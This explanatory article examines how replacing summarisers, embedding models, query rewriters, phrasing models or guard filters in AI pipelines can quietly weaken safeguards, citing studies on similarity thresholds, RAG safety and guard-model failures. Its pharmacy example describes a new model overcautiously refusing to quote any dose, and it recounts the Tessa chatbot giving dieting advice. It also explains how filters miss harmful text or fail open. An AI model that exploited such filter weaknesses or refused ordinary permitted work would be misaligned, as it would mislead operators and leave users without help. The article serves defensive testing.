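Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers questions from summaries of medicine leaflets. The leaflet for one painkiller says that children under 12 must not take it. The old summariser writes, "For pain. One tablet with food, up to three times a day. Not for under-12s." The operator replaces it with a model that writes more naturally. The new model writes, "To relieve pain, take one tablet with food up to three times a day."

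Everything in the new summary is true, and users may well prefer it. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives preferred AI-written versions of medical reports to those written by professionals, but both expert reviewers judged the human versions more complete. Users can therefore give higher ratings to a summariser that leaves out more.

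A parent now asks how much to give a ten-year-old. The phrasing model is told to answer only from the text supplied, so it recommends one tablet up to three times a day. A filter that compares the answer with the summary finds that they agree. A filter for dangerous advice doesn't block the answer because the dose is ordinary. A cautious phrasing model might notice that the summary doesn't mention children and decline to answer, but the operator would be relying on an unwritten guardrail.

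To catch this, a pharmacist can list the facts from the original leaflet that every summary must contain, such as who must not take the medicine and the maximum dose. A person or a judge model then looks for each fact in the new summary. Searching for the words "under-12s" wouldn't be enough, because it would reject the correct statement "only for people aged 12 or over" and accept the dangerous one "under-12s should take half a tablet".

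Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, call the resulting score Critical Atom Recall:

recall = required facts that survive ÷ all required facts

Their list of errors includes facts that the summary weakens or reverses, so changing "must not take" to "may not suit" should count as a loss.

A higher average can hide regressions. Suppose 50 leaflets contain 400 required facts, and the old summariser keeps 372 of them (93%) while the new one keeps 380 (95%). The new summariser keeps 20 facts that the old one lost, but it loses 12 that the old one kept, including the age limit. Someone has to read all 12 before deciding whether the new model is an improvement.

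The operator could keep the new summariser and have ordinary code copy the leaflet's "Do not take" section directly to the phrasing model, which applies pinning to a document. Summarising each section separately may also help. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, medical experts judged hospital summaries complete in 92% of ratings when the model simplified them section by section, and in 78% when it simplified the whole text at once. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

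### Tests for a new summariser

The first test should count how many of the required facts each summariser keeps. Both the old and new models should summarise the same originals under the length limit the product will use, and should repeat each summary several times because the output varies. The list of required facts must come from the originals, because a list based on the old summaries would leave out anything the old model dropped.

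Writing such lists for thousands of documents may be impractical. Lin and colleagues trained a model on past hospital summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include. A second model checks whether the new summary covers the 100 most important sentences. In 25 cases, the method found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful. It can check any summariser's output, but it needs a large archive of summaries written by people.

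Existing safeguards need testing with the new model too. *CARE* (2026) describes an error-control layer for medical summaries that operators can recalibrate for each summariser. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026), adding retrieval made GPT-4o's health summaries more faithful to the records but did not change the faithfulness of two other models' summaries.

If the summariser shortens conversations, the tester should place each of the operator's rules early in a long, realistic session and run as many compactions as a real session would. In Chen's tests, violations reached 78% after four compactions. The tester then checks whether the rule is still in the summary, and sends one request that would break it and a similar one that is allowed. For the first check, the tester can adapt Wang and colleagues' prompt, which has a judge model decide only whether a reader could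 recover the instruction from the summary. The judge's verdicts matched a person's in all 50 cases they compared.

The filter needs its own test wherever it reads summaries. Trukhina and Vashkelis recommend applying safety checks to both the original and the compressed text. If the filter flags an original but passes its summary, the summariser has removed what triggered the flag. If this happens more often with the new summariser than with the old one, the swap has weakened the filter.

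Finally, each lost fact or rule should have an end-to-end test that runs through the product's phrasing model and filter. For the leaflet, the tester asks about the ten-year-old and reads the answer that the parent would receive.

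## Replacing the model that retrieves

A summariser can work only with the documents that the retriever finds, so a new embedding model affects every later stage. It can also disable guardrails unrelated to search. Many systems use an embedding model to recognise forbidden topics or to check whether two texts mean the same thing, and these checks usually depend on a fixed similarity threshold chosen for the old model.

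### Similarity scores and thresholds

The list of numbers that an embedding model produces for a text is a vector, usually with several hundred or several thousand entries. Most systems compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

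Pipelines use these scores in two ways. A search ranks passages by score and keeps, say, the top ten, so only the order matters. A threshold check compares a score with a fixed number. For example, a filter might block any question that scores 0.80 or more against a list of forbidden questions.

A new embedding model usually ranks pairs of texts in much the same order as the old one but gives them different scores. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, used six popular models to score 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had already rated for similarity. All six put the pairs in roughly the same order as the human raters. But a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another, while people rated 24.5% of them that high.

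The scores differ because training concentrates them in a different part of the scale for each model. E5, an embedding model, gives scores between 0.7 and 1.0 because of one training setting, according to a reply in the discussion *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*. OpenAI's newer embedding models give lower scores than its older one. In the blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold*, five unrelated words have an average similarity of about 85% with the older model and 43% with the newer ones. On OpenAI's forum, a developer in *Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?* lowered a relevance threshold from 0.7 to 0.2 for the new model. Another, in *Query embedding threshold evaluation with curbing dimension*, kept a threshold of 0.79 and got no search results.

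Re-ranking can go wrong for the same reason. Some re-rankers use a second model that reads the question and passage together, and others apply fixed weights, as GOV.UK Chat's does. Suppose a pipeline multiplies each similarity score by 1 for current pages and by 0.8 for archived ones. With the old embedding model, a current page scores 0.75 and an archived page 0.90, which the weight reduces to 0.72, so the current page comes first. The new model scores them 0.40 and 0.60. Weighting reduces the archived page's score to 0.48, so it now comes first, although the weights are the same and both models scored the archived page higher before weighting.

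### A topic block that never fires

Suppose a bank's chatbot must not give investment advice. The operator stores 50 typical requests for such advice, and ordinary code blocks any question whose similarity to one of them is 0.80 or more. To test this, staff label 200 real requests for investment advice and 1,000 permitted questions. With the old embedding model, the code misses 20 of the 200 requests and wrongly blocks 30 of the 1,000 permitted questions.

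The operator then installs a better embedding model whose scores run lower. None of the 200 requests scores above 0.71, so the block never fires. The software reports no error, and the false alarm rate drops to zero, which customers may welcome. If the scores had risen instead, the block would have stopped ordinary questions and people would have complained. A threshold for discarding irrelevant passages fails in the opposite direction. Lower scores leave the search with no results, which someone soon notices, while higher scores let irrelevant passages through with no obvious sign of failure.

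To reset the block, staff score the same labelled questions with the new model and count the errors at several thresholds.

| Model and threshold | Forbidden questions missed, of 200 | Permitted questions blocked, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.80 | 20 (10%) | 30 (3%) |
| New model, 0.80 | 200 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| New model, 0.55 | 44 (22%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| New model, 0.48 | 20 (10%) | 17 (1.7%) |
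| New model, 0.45 | 12 (6%) | 30 (3%) |
| New model, 0.40 | 6 (3%) | 85 (8.5%) |

A threshold of 0.48 keeps the old miss rate with fewer false alarms, and 0.45 keeps the old false alarm rate with fewer misses. If the new model separated the two groups less well than the old one, no threshold would match both old rates. The operator could then use the new model for search and keep the old embedding model for the block for as long as the supplier offers it.

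These counts are imprecise. With 200 forbidden examples, a measured miss rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 6% to 15%. The new model may also miss a different 20 questions than the old one did, so staff should read the ones it misses. Tacheny compared models two at a time and found that they disagreed about which of two sentence pairs was more similar in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons.

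Tacheny proposes converting each model's scores to a common scale instead, by fitting an increasing curve to pairs that people have rated. A threshold of 0.8 on the converted scores was about equally strict for all six models. People had rated 79% to 86% of the accepted pairs at least 0.8, compared with 29% to 73% before conversion. But the converted scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions. The operator therefore still needs labelled examples from its own product.

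A threshold can be set without labels only where something else can confirm a match. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each model without labels, because four other checks determine which pieces of code are compatible. A topic block has no such checks, so it needs labels.

### When no threshold works

Resetting a threshold helps only if the scores separate acceptable from unacceptable text. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard in a working agent system that was supposed to detect when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. The guard raised an alarm when the similarity between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none, because the lowest score was 0.832. Changing "withhold the study drug"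 to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608, because almost every word stayed the same.

Frias then replaced the guard's embedding model with the one that did best in the audit, and the guard still performed no better than chance. Blocking a topic is easier, since the topic of a question is usually clear from its words. But a topic block may have the same problem if the bank permits "What is a share fund?" and forbids "Which share fund should I buy?"

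Another of Frias's attempted repairs accounted for how many words the two texts shared. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, it scored 75% on the project's own test cases but 53% on cases written in a separate session. For the bank, this means choosing the new threshold on one set of questions and checking it on another set that different people wrote.

### Moving the documents to the new model

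Vectors from two models aren't comparable, even if they contain the same number of values. An operator that replaces the embedding model therefore has to encode every document again and build a new search index. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) tested searches without this step, using the new model to encode the questions but keeping the old model's vectors in an index of a million texts. In three collections, recall (the share of the new model's ten best matches that a search returns) was only 59% to 72% of what a rebuilt index would give.

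Operators can build the new index alongside the old one and switch when it is ready, run both for a while, or re-encode documents gradually in the background. Vejendla proposes a fourth option, an adapter that maps each question's new vector into the old model's vector space. The adapter is trained on about 20,000 documents that both models have encoded, to bring the mapped vectors as close as possible to the old ones. The simplest version only rotates the vectors, and the most complex is a small neural network. On text, the adapters recovered 95% to 99% of the recall of a full rebuild and added less than a hundredth of a millisecond to each search.

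Even a result that looks this close to a full upgrade may be worse than no upgrade. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, point out that an adapter is worth using only if it beats the old model. They measured recall differently, as the share of human-judged relevant documents that were retrieved. In one typical upgrade, the old model found 83.4% of these and the new one 88.1%, so an adapter had to reach 94.7% of the new model's recall to equal the old model. The best of five kinds of adapter reached 64%. Across the 15 genuine model changes for which they compared adapters, adapters beat the old model in only one, by less than half a percentage point.

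An adapter also only postpones re-encoding, since an operator must eventually re-encode every document to retire the old index. Zhao and colleagues got better results by using the old index to retrieve 50 candidate documents for each question and the new model to re-rank them. In the same upgrade, recall came within a quarter of a percentage point of the new model's after the system had re-encoded 26.4% of the documents.

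These shortcuts affect which pages can reach a user. The forgotten page of dangerous advice described earlier ranks fortieth under the old model and third under the new one. If the old index supplies 50 documents, the new model can move the page into the top ten. If it supplies 25, the page can't reach users until the system switches to the new index, so a test at the start of the migration would miss it.

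Keeping the old index's structure can also make searches miss good matches. Large indexes link each document to its neighbours, and a search follows these links. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair*, gave every document a new vector but kept the old links. Searches then found 75.5% to 99.4% of the best matches, depending on which old model was used to build the index, compared with 99.8% for a new index.

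### What 95 to 99% recall leaves out

Vejendla's figures measure how closely an adapter's results match the new model's, not whether a search returns restricted or outdated pages. An adapter that scored 100% would therefore repeat any mistakes the new model makes, such as ranking a withdrawn page first.

Average recall also doesn't show which documents changed. If a service handles 10,000 requests a day and retrieves ten documents for each, 99% recall means that about 1,000 of the 100,000 results are documents that a rebuilt index would not have returned. The recall figure is the same whether those documents are harmless near-duplicates or old versions of the right page.

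The errors are also spread unevenly. Vejendla found that many of the questions on which the adapter lost results involved rare names or documents on the boundary between two topics. In a separate test on artificial data, half of the document categories had changed in a more complicated way than the others. A single adapter recovered 85% of recall, while two specialised adapters recovered 94%. Errors could similarly be much more common than average in a small set of confidential or superseded pages, which might be retrieved too often or too rarely.

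### How better search can produce more harmful answers

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) bypassed the retriever and gave models chosen Wikipedia articles directly, to see how much a system's safety can depend on the retriever missing dangerous pages. Five open-weight models were asked 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, an article containing at least part of the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless articles. The table shows the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

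| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer isn't always harmful, so the study also counted an answer as unsafe when at least two of three guard models flagged it. Those rates were lower, but for every model they were highest when the documents contained the answer. By this measure, Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when given either documents containing the answer or articles on the same topic. An operator who chose a phrasing model from tests without retrieval could therefore pick one that is less safe than the alternatives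 when used with retrieval.

Better search moves harmful questions from the "same topic" column to the "answer in the documents" column. If r is the share of harmful questions for which the retriever finds a page with the answer, and it otherwise finds pages on the same topic, then

share answered = r × (rate with the answer) + (1 − r) × (rate with the topic only)

Suppose a new embedding model raises r from 30% to 60% while the phrasing model stays the same. The share of harmful questions answered correctly would rise from 15.4% to 26.5% with Llama-3.1-8B as the phrasing model, and from 37.0% to 56.7% with Qwen. These figures assume that the document store contains the dangerous information, which is more likely for a large general collection than for a bank's help pages.

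Better search also removes some apparent refusals. With random documents, the models often declined because they couldn't find the answer, not because the request was harmful. A test that counts both as refusals would overstate the system's safety, since the first kind stops once the search succeeds.

### Whether harmless documents make models less safe

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), an earlier and larger study, found that even harmless documents can weaken a model's refusals. It tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without a set of five Wikipedia paragraphs. With the paragraphs, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and most of the other models also became much less safe. Only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer, and when Llama-3-8B had only safe paragraphs, it still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time.

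An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that some models used harmless information for harmful purposes, such as using an article on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting that denial. Others added dangerous details from their training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources.

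Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw a clear rise in harmful answers with harmless documents in only one model, Qwen. Compared with no documents, same-topic articles left the rate of harmful answers about the same or lower for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, and raised it slightly from a very low level for Phi. The difference between the two studies is striking for Llama, because they tested neighbouring versions of the same small model.

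The studies may disagree partly because they define "harmless" differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a model to confirm that the same-topic articles did not contain the answer. An and colleagues labelled a document unsafe only if two models both flagged it, so some of their "safe" paragraphs may have helped the model answer. Their questions also covered tasks that *RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out, such as writing misleading content and giving specialised advice, where a model can misuse a harmless source. Neither study shows how much each difference matters.

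The tested models are also old. An and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* date from 2024 or early 2025, and all five are small. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking them the test questions would break the suppliers' terms of use. Current models may behave quite differently. Neither study included the filters that a finished product would have.

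Neither study replaced one embedding model with another. An and colleagues used BM25, an older method that matches keywords. The studies show that the documents a model receives can change how safely it answers, and that the size of the change depends on the model. Operators have to run their own tests to find out how much a particular change of retriever matters.

### Replacing the query rewriter

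Rewriting a question before the search doesn't always improve the results. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) tested this on three collections with four versions of the retriever. Kotte scored the top ten results by how relevant they were and how high the relevant ones ranked. Rewriting lowered the average score by 9.0% for questions about personal finance and raised it by 5.1% for questions about COVID-19, though there were only 50 of those. It barely changed the score for scientific claims. Kotte uses "harm" to mean worse search results, and the study did not measure dangerous answers.

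The rewrites that did most damage on finance questions fell into four groups:

- **Changed terms.** The rewriter replaced "transfer" with "rollover" in a question about moving shares into a retirement account, but the relevant page used only "transfer".
- **Invented context.** A question about taking over someone's payments became one about e-commerce platforms.
- **Too much detail.** A general question about a tax form became a question about one variant of it.
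- **Formal wording.** "Doing your homework" on shares became "conducting independent research", which no longer matched the page.

Rewriting queries about COVID-19 helped because it replaced inconsistent names for the virus with the name that appeared in most documents. A rewriter that improves retrieval from one document store may therefore worsen retrieval from another.

On the finance questions, the score with one of the retrievers fell by 10.3% when Ministral 8B was the rewriter and by 7.7% when GPT-4o mini was. The share of questions that got worse results also depended on the prompt. It was 23.6% when Kotte told the rewriter to preserve technical terms and add no constraints, 35.3% with the standard prompt, and 42.4% with one that encouraged expansion. An operator who changes the rewriter should check whether the old prompt suits the new model before assuming that the model is at fault.

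Replacing the model that rewrites questions for the search can lead to a dangerous answer. Suppose a customer of the pharmacy chatbot asks about a painkiller and then adds, "What about my son? He's ten." The old rewriter produces "Can a ten-year-old take this painkiller?" and the search finds the page on children. The new one produces "What is the recommended dose of this painkiller?" and the search finds the adult dose. If the model that phrases the answer also receives only the rewritten question, nothing in its input shows that the patient is a child.

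The rewriter can also interfere with the topic block. If the block checks only the user's original words, it may miss a vague follow-up whose meaning becomes clear only after rewriting. Checking only the rewritten question may miss something the rewriter removed. Checking both takes little compute when the check is a similarity comparison. Rewritten questions may also score differently against the stored examples, so replacing the rewriter is another reason to remeasure the threshold.

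### Tests for a new retriever

The first step is to find every threshold that depends on the embedding model, including those in third-party software. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI systems, has a filter that discards near-duplicate documents at a similarity of 0.95 by default. LlamaIndex, another toolkit, has an answer checker with a default threshold of 0.8. Frias searched code for such checks and opened 11 of the results, nine of which compared a similarity score with a fixed number. Each check then needs its own labelled examples, scored by both the old and new models.

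The next test covers pages that users should not see, such as confidential, withdrawn or dangerous ones. For each page, the tester writes several questions it would answer and records its rank under both models. Any page that newly enters the results sent to the phrasing model needs attention, even if average search quality has improved. Removing the page from the store is the surest remedy. If some users are allowed to see it, ordinary code can check permissions and expiry dates before passing it on, whatever its rank.

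Such a list covers only the pages that someone remembered. The tester should also run a large sample of real questions through both retrievers and read the documents that only the new one returns. Given Vejendla's findings, the sample should include many rare names and questions that fall between two topics. If the operator uses an adapter or re-encodes documents gradually, the tester must run this comparison on the temporary system as well as the final one.

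Operators can use the four conditions of *RAG-Safety-Bench* to test the phrasing model on their own documents. They ask the same unacceptable questions with no documents, with a page that contains the answer, with related pages, and with irrelevant pages. If the model refuses only when the answer is missing, the system's safety depends on the search failing to find it, and a better embedding model will remove that protection.

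To check a new rewriter, the tester compares the original and rewritten questions and looks for lost conditions, such as an age, a date or the word "not". The tester should then run a few of these cases through the whole pipeline. In the pharmacy example, the tester would ask about the painkiller, add that the patient is ten, and check the dose in the final answer.

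## Replacing the model that phrases the answer, or the filter that checks it

Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, could originally send only replies that people had written in advance, so it had no phrasing model. University researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. The researchers tested this version in a six-month clinical trial, and NEDA put it on its website in February 2022, according to Futurism. Later that year Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies.

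In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answers included advice to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

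Maxwell pointed out that this advice might sound harmless to most people. A filter for generally dangerous content would probably have passed it for the same reason. Before the upgrade, Tessa hardly needed a filter, because its fixed list of replies ruled out anything unexpected. The upgrade removed that guardrail, and the clinical trial had not covered the new kind of reply.

Cass and NEDA disagree about who authorised the change. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, told Michigan Public that it was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, replied that Cass never told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it. They also disagree about earlier warnings. In October 2022 NEDA passed on a complaint that Tessa was recommending "healthy" snacks. Rauws said those words came from prewritten text, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the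 original team, denied that her team had written them. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer in early 2023, but Thompson did not know which answer he meant. A log of which component and version wrote each reply would have settled much of this.

Most operators replace one generative model with another, which is a smaller change than Tessa's. But developers tune the filter on one model's answers and write prompts to suit one model's behavior, so replacing either the phrasing model or the filter can still leave the two poorly matched.

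### A prompt written for the old model

Developers usually write a system prompt by trial and error, adding instructions until one particular model behaves well. Some of those instructions make up for that model's weaknesses, and developers don't write instructions for what it already does well.

Suppose the old phrasing model in the pharmacy chatbot kept offering diagnoses, so the developers added "NEVER give medical advice" to its prompt. The old model then stopped diagnosing but still quoted doses from the leaflets. Given the same prompt, the new model takes the instruction literally and refuses to quote any dose, which is too cautious. The prompt also asks for short answers. The old model still ended its short answers by suggesting a pharmacist, but the new one leaves that out to save words, so the chatbot is now less careful about sending people to help.

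*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline in which a second model rewrites any answer that a filter has flagged, and the filter then checks the rewrite. With the same handwritten prompt template, the filter blocked 5 of 120 rewrites by the small model Qwen3-4B and 13 of 120 by GPT-5. The difference could be chance, but the more capable model was no better at satisfying the filter.

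The wording of refusals varies too, which can mislead an operator who counts them. Hu and colleagues reviewed 72 rewrites that declined a request. Only 38% contained the words "I can't assist", so a dashboard that searched for that phrase would have missed most of them. After a swap, such a dashboard could show fewer refusals even if the new model refuses just as often in different words.

Format matters because ordinary code has to process the answer. GOV.UK Chat's phrasing model receives and returns JSON, a text format with labelled fields. The Government Digital Service reports that structured formats and other prompt changes made answers more accurate and helped to prevent invented links. Suppose code checks every link in a "sources" field, but a new model puts its links in the body of the answer instead. The check finds nothing wrong because the field is empty, and the user receives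 unchecked links.

### How a filter fails on a new model's text

A filter learns what unacceptable text looks like from examples, and the new model's answers may differ from those examples, most obviously in length. Hu and colleagues tested two filters designed mainly for short text resembling a user's request. One was trained on messages from ToxicChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, where half the messages have 12 words or fewer. GPT-5's answers to those messages averaged 438 words, and a tenth of them were longer than 1,100 words. The filter missed 35 of the 75 answers that an automatic grader judged harmful. The other filter, Microsoft's commercial Azure AI Content Safety, missed 30 of the 46 answers that people judged harmful. The study doesn't establish that length caused these misses.

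A new model may also produce a different kind of text, such as a record of the tools it used. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that guard models often failed on formats they had not been trained on. AgentDoG-4B, built for records of agents' actions, did best on those records but worse at applying a written policy. PolicyGuard-4B did well on a test of policy violations but failed on the agents' records. An operator whose new phrasing model can send emails as well as answer questions may therefore need another filter.

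The filters' confidence was also unreliable. If a filter is 90% confident in a group of verdicts but only 60% of them are correct, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 30 points. Every public guard model that Pham and colleagues tested had an average gap above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. This undermines any pipeline that automatically passes or blocks answers above a chosen confidence level, because the operator chose that level using the old model's text. Further training on 1,000 cases, each written in several formats, raised a small guard model's F1 on the unfamiliar formats by an average of 45 points. Its performance on ordinary requests and answers barely changed.

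Replacing the model that phrases the answer can unintentionally change the language of the answer. If the old model always replied in English and the new one replies in the language of the question, a filter tuned on English may have to check Welsh or Bangla. Kabir and colleagues' results in Bangla, described earlier, suggest that guard models perform very unevenly in this situation.

### When the code can't read the filter's reply

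A language model used as a filter sends its verdict as text, which ordinary code has to interpret. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the reply `False | None` in GOV.UK Chat means the draft is acceptable, and `True | "3, 4"` means it breaks rules 3 and 4.

Suppose a new model in this role gives correct verdicts but adds explanations. It might write "False | None. The answer follows every rule." or "The answer gives legal advice. True | "3"". If the code passes a draft only when the reply is exactly "False | None", the first reply will cause it to block an acceptable draft. If the code blocks a draft only when the reply begins with "True", the second reply will cause it to pass a draft that gives legal advice.

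| New model's reply | Code that passes only the exact approval | Code that blocks only replies starting with "True" |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the set pattern | Passes a good answer | Passes a good answer |
| Approval, then an explanation | Blocks a good answer | Passes a good answer |
| Explanation, then a broken rule | Blocks a bad answer | Passes a bad answer |

Engineers call the first version fail-closed, because it blocks whatever it can't read, and the second fail-open. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes the pattern but not what happens to a reply that doesn't match it. The Government Digital Service's official record of the system states that users receive an answer only after the guardrails have passed it, which implies that an unreadable reply blocks the answer.

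Unreadable replies can be common. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried several guard models with prompt templates written for other models. The code couldn't interpret 13% to 21% of the replies from one of them, Nemotron-Safety-8B. Young estimated that 13.6% of Nemotron's replies and 11.1% of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's answered the user's request instead of judging it.

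In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 100 drafts were unacceptable, and the filter had a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Suppose a new filter is just as accurate, but the code can't read 15% of its replies, spread evenly over good and bad drafts.

| | Bad answers shown | Good answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All replies readable | 5 | 198 |
| 15% unreadable, code fails open | 19 | 168 |
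| 15% unreadable, code fails closed | 4 | 1,653 |

Failing open nearly quadruples the leaks, and the fall in blocked answers looks like an improvement. Failing closed blocks about one good answer in six, so users complain and someone investigates. Failing closed is therefore usually better, provided the operator can fix the fault quickly.

Some software fails open unless the developer changes a setting. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a guardrail in the company's toolkit for adding guardrails to applications can't run, such as when its model name is invalid, the toolkit by default reports no problem and lets the request continue. The documentation calls this "Fail-Safe Mode". A stricter setting raises an error instead. The default is risky when a supplier retires the filter's model, because every call to the filter may start to fail while the chatbot keeps answering.

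KAITO, open-source software for hosting models, returns an error instead of the answer when its output scanner fails, according to KAITO's *RAG Output Guardrails*. But if it can't load a new set of rules, it logs the failure and continues with the old ones. An operator could therefore install new rules along with a new model and not notice that the rules never took effect.

Many suppliers let developers restrict a model's reply to a fixed format. This prevents most unreadable replies, but the verdict can still be wrong.

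### Choosing a new filter

Published scores are a poor guide for choosing a replacement filter. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. The table shows the share of prompts that each of five models judged correctly.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
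| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The two sets aren't directly comparable, because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. But this doesn't explain the gap for Qwen3Guard. Going by Young's totals, it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. The public prompts may have been in its training data, though Young couldn't prove it. Young also wrote the new prompts to be hard to recognise, so they don't measure how the filters would do on ordinary traffic. Young tested ten small, downloadable models and no commercial filters.

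The share of harmful prompts a filter stops can also depend on the code around it. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly approved 12.5%. The other 37.6% presumably got replies without a readable verdict. If so, a pipeline that blocks prompts when it can't read a verdict (fails closed) would have stopped 87.5% of the harmful prompts, while one that lets them through (fails open) would have stopped only 49.9%.

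Moving to a larger model in the same family doesn't always help. LlamaGuard-3-1B caught 57.6% of harmful prompts and passed 64.1% of harmless ones, while LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21.8% and passed 97.3%. Replacing the 1B model with the 8B model would therefore have sharply reduced false alarms but let through far more harmful prompts.

An operator who replaces the filter also needs to check its prompt, because keeping the old one might reduce accuracy very little or a lot, depending on the new filter. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt templates, and its best result came from a template written for another model. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point.

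### Blocking too much

A filter that blocks good answers fails its users as well. Someone who asks for a crisis line and is refused may not ask again. Operators can respond to complaints by loosening the filter, which lets more harmful answers through.

Hu and colleagues measured both kinds of failure across the whole system. Annotators wrote 1,250 requests, 618 of them harmful, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one. The researchers then applied the Azure filter to the requests, the answers or both. They counted an answer as useful if it reached the user, was harmless and was relevant, so a refusal that addressed the request could count.

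| Position of the filter | Useful answers | Harmful answers shown | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,175 | 46 | 0 |
| On requests only | 598 | 16 | 41 |
| On answers only | 1,071 | 30 | 26 |
| On both | 573 | 12 | 65 |

Using a request filter as well as the answer filter prevented 18 harmful answers, but it blocked 39 more safe requests and nearly halved the number of useful answers. Many of the lost answers were good responses to harmful requests. The differences are much smaller in ordinary traffic, where most requests are safe. In a replay of about 150,000 real requests, removing the request filter reduced the share of safe requests blocked from 0.118% to 0.093%. The harmful share of the answers shown rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%, though an automatic grader judged which answers were harmful and nobody checked its labels.

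Filtering only the answers worked well largely because the phrasing models gave harmful answers to only 37 of the 618 harmful requests. A replacement that refused less often would send more harmful answers to a filter that missed 30 of the 46 it read. An operator who chose the filter's position to suit the old phrasing model should therefore test the other positions again. An agent also needs a check before it acts, because a filter on its final answer can't undo a payment or an email.

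Filters sometimes block an appropriate answer to a harmful request. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a user claimed that Hindus were less successful because they were less intelligent. The model explained why this was false, but the filter flagged the explanation, and the rewriting model replaced it with a short refusal that mentioned a policy on stereotypes. Annotators rated both versions safe and relevant, so the overall scores didn't reflect the loss of the explanation.

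### Rewriting flagged answers

Rewriting can recover most of the answers that a filter would otherwise block. In the same test, the filter flagged 120 answers and a small model rewrote them. The filter passed 117 of the rewrites, and people judged all 117 safe and relevant. This raised the number of useful answers from 1,071 to 1,188. The number of harmful answers shown stayed at 30 because the filter had never flagged them.

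The rewriting prompts also depend on the filter. Hu and colleagues improved them with an automatic method that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps those that score well. In the public version of the system, 60% of the score came from passing the filter, 30% from relevance and 10% from a separate judgement of harmlessness. The resulting prompts are suited to what one filter accepts, so the researchers optimised them separately for each of their two filters.

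An operator who changes the filter has to repeat that work, which means collecting answers that the new filter flags, labelling them for harm and relevance, running the optimisation again and testing the whole system. The components that classify the user's intention and subject can stay, because they don't depend on the filter. Hu and colleagues report no test of an old prompt with a new filter, so the effect of skipping these steps is unknown. It may sometimes be small, since in their main test a handwritten template left 5 answers blocked, and optimised prompts with the same rewriting model left 3 or 4.

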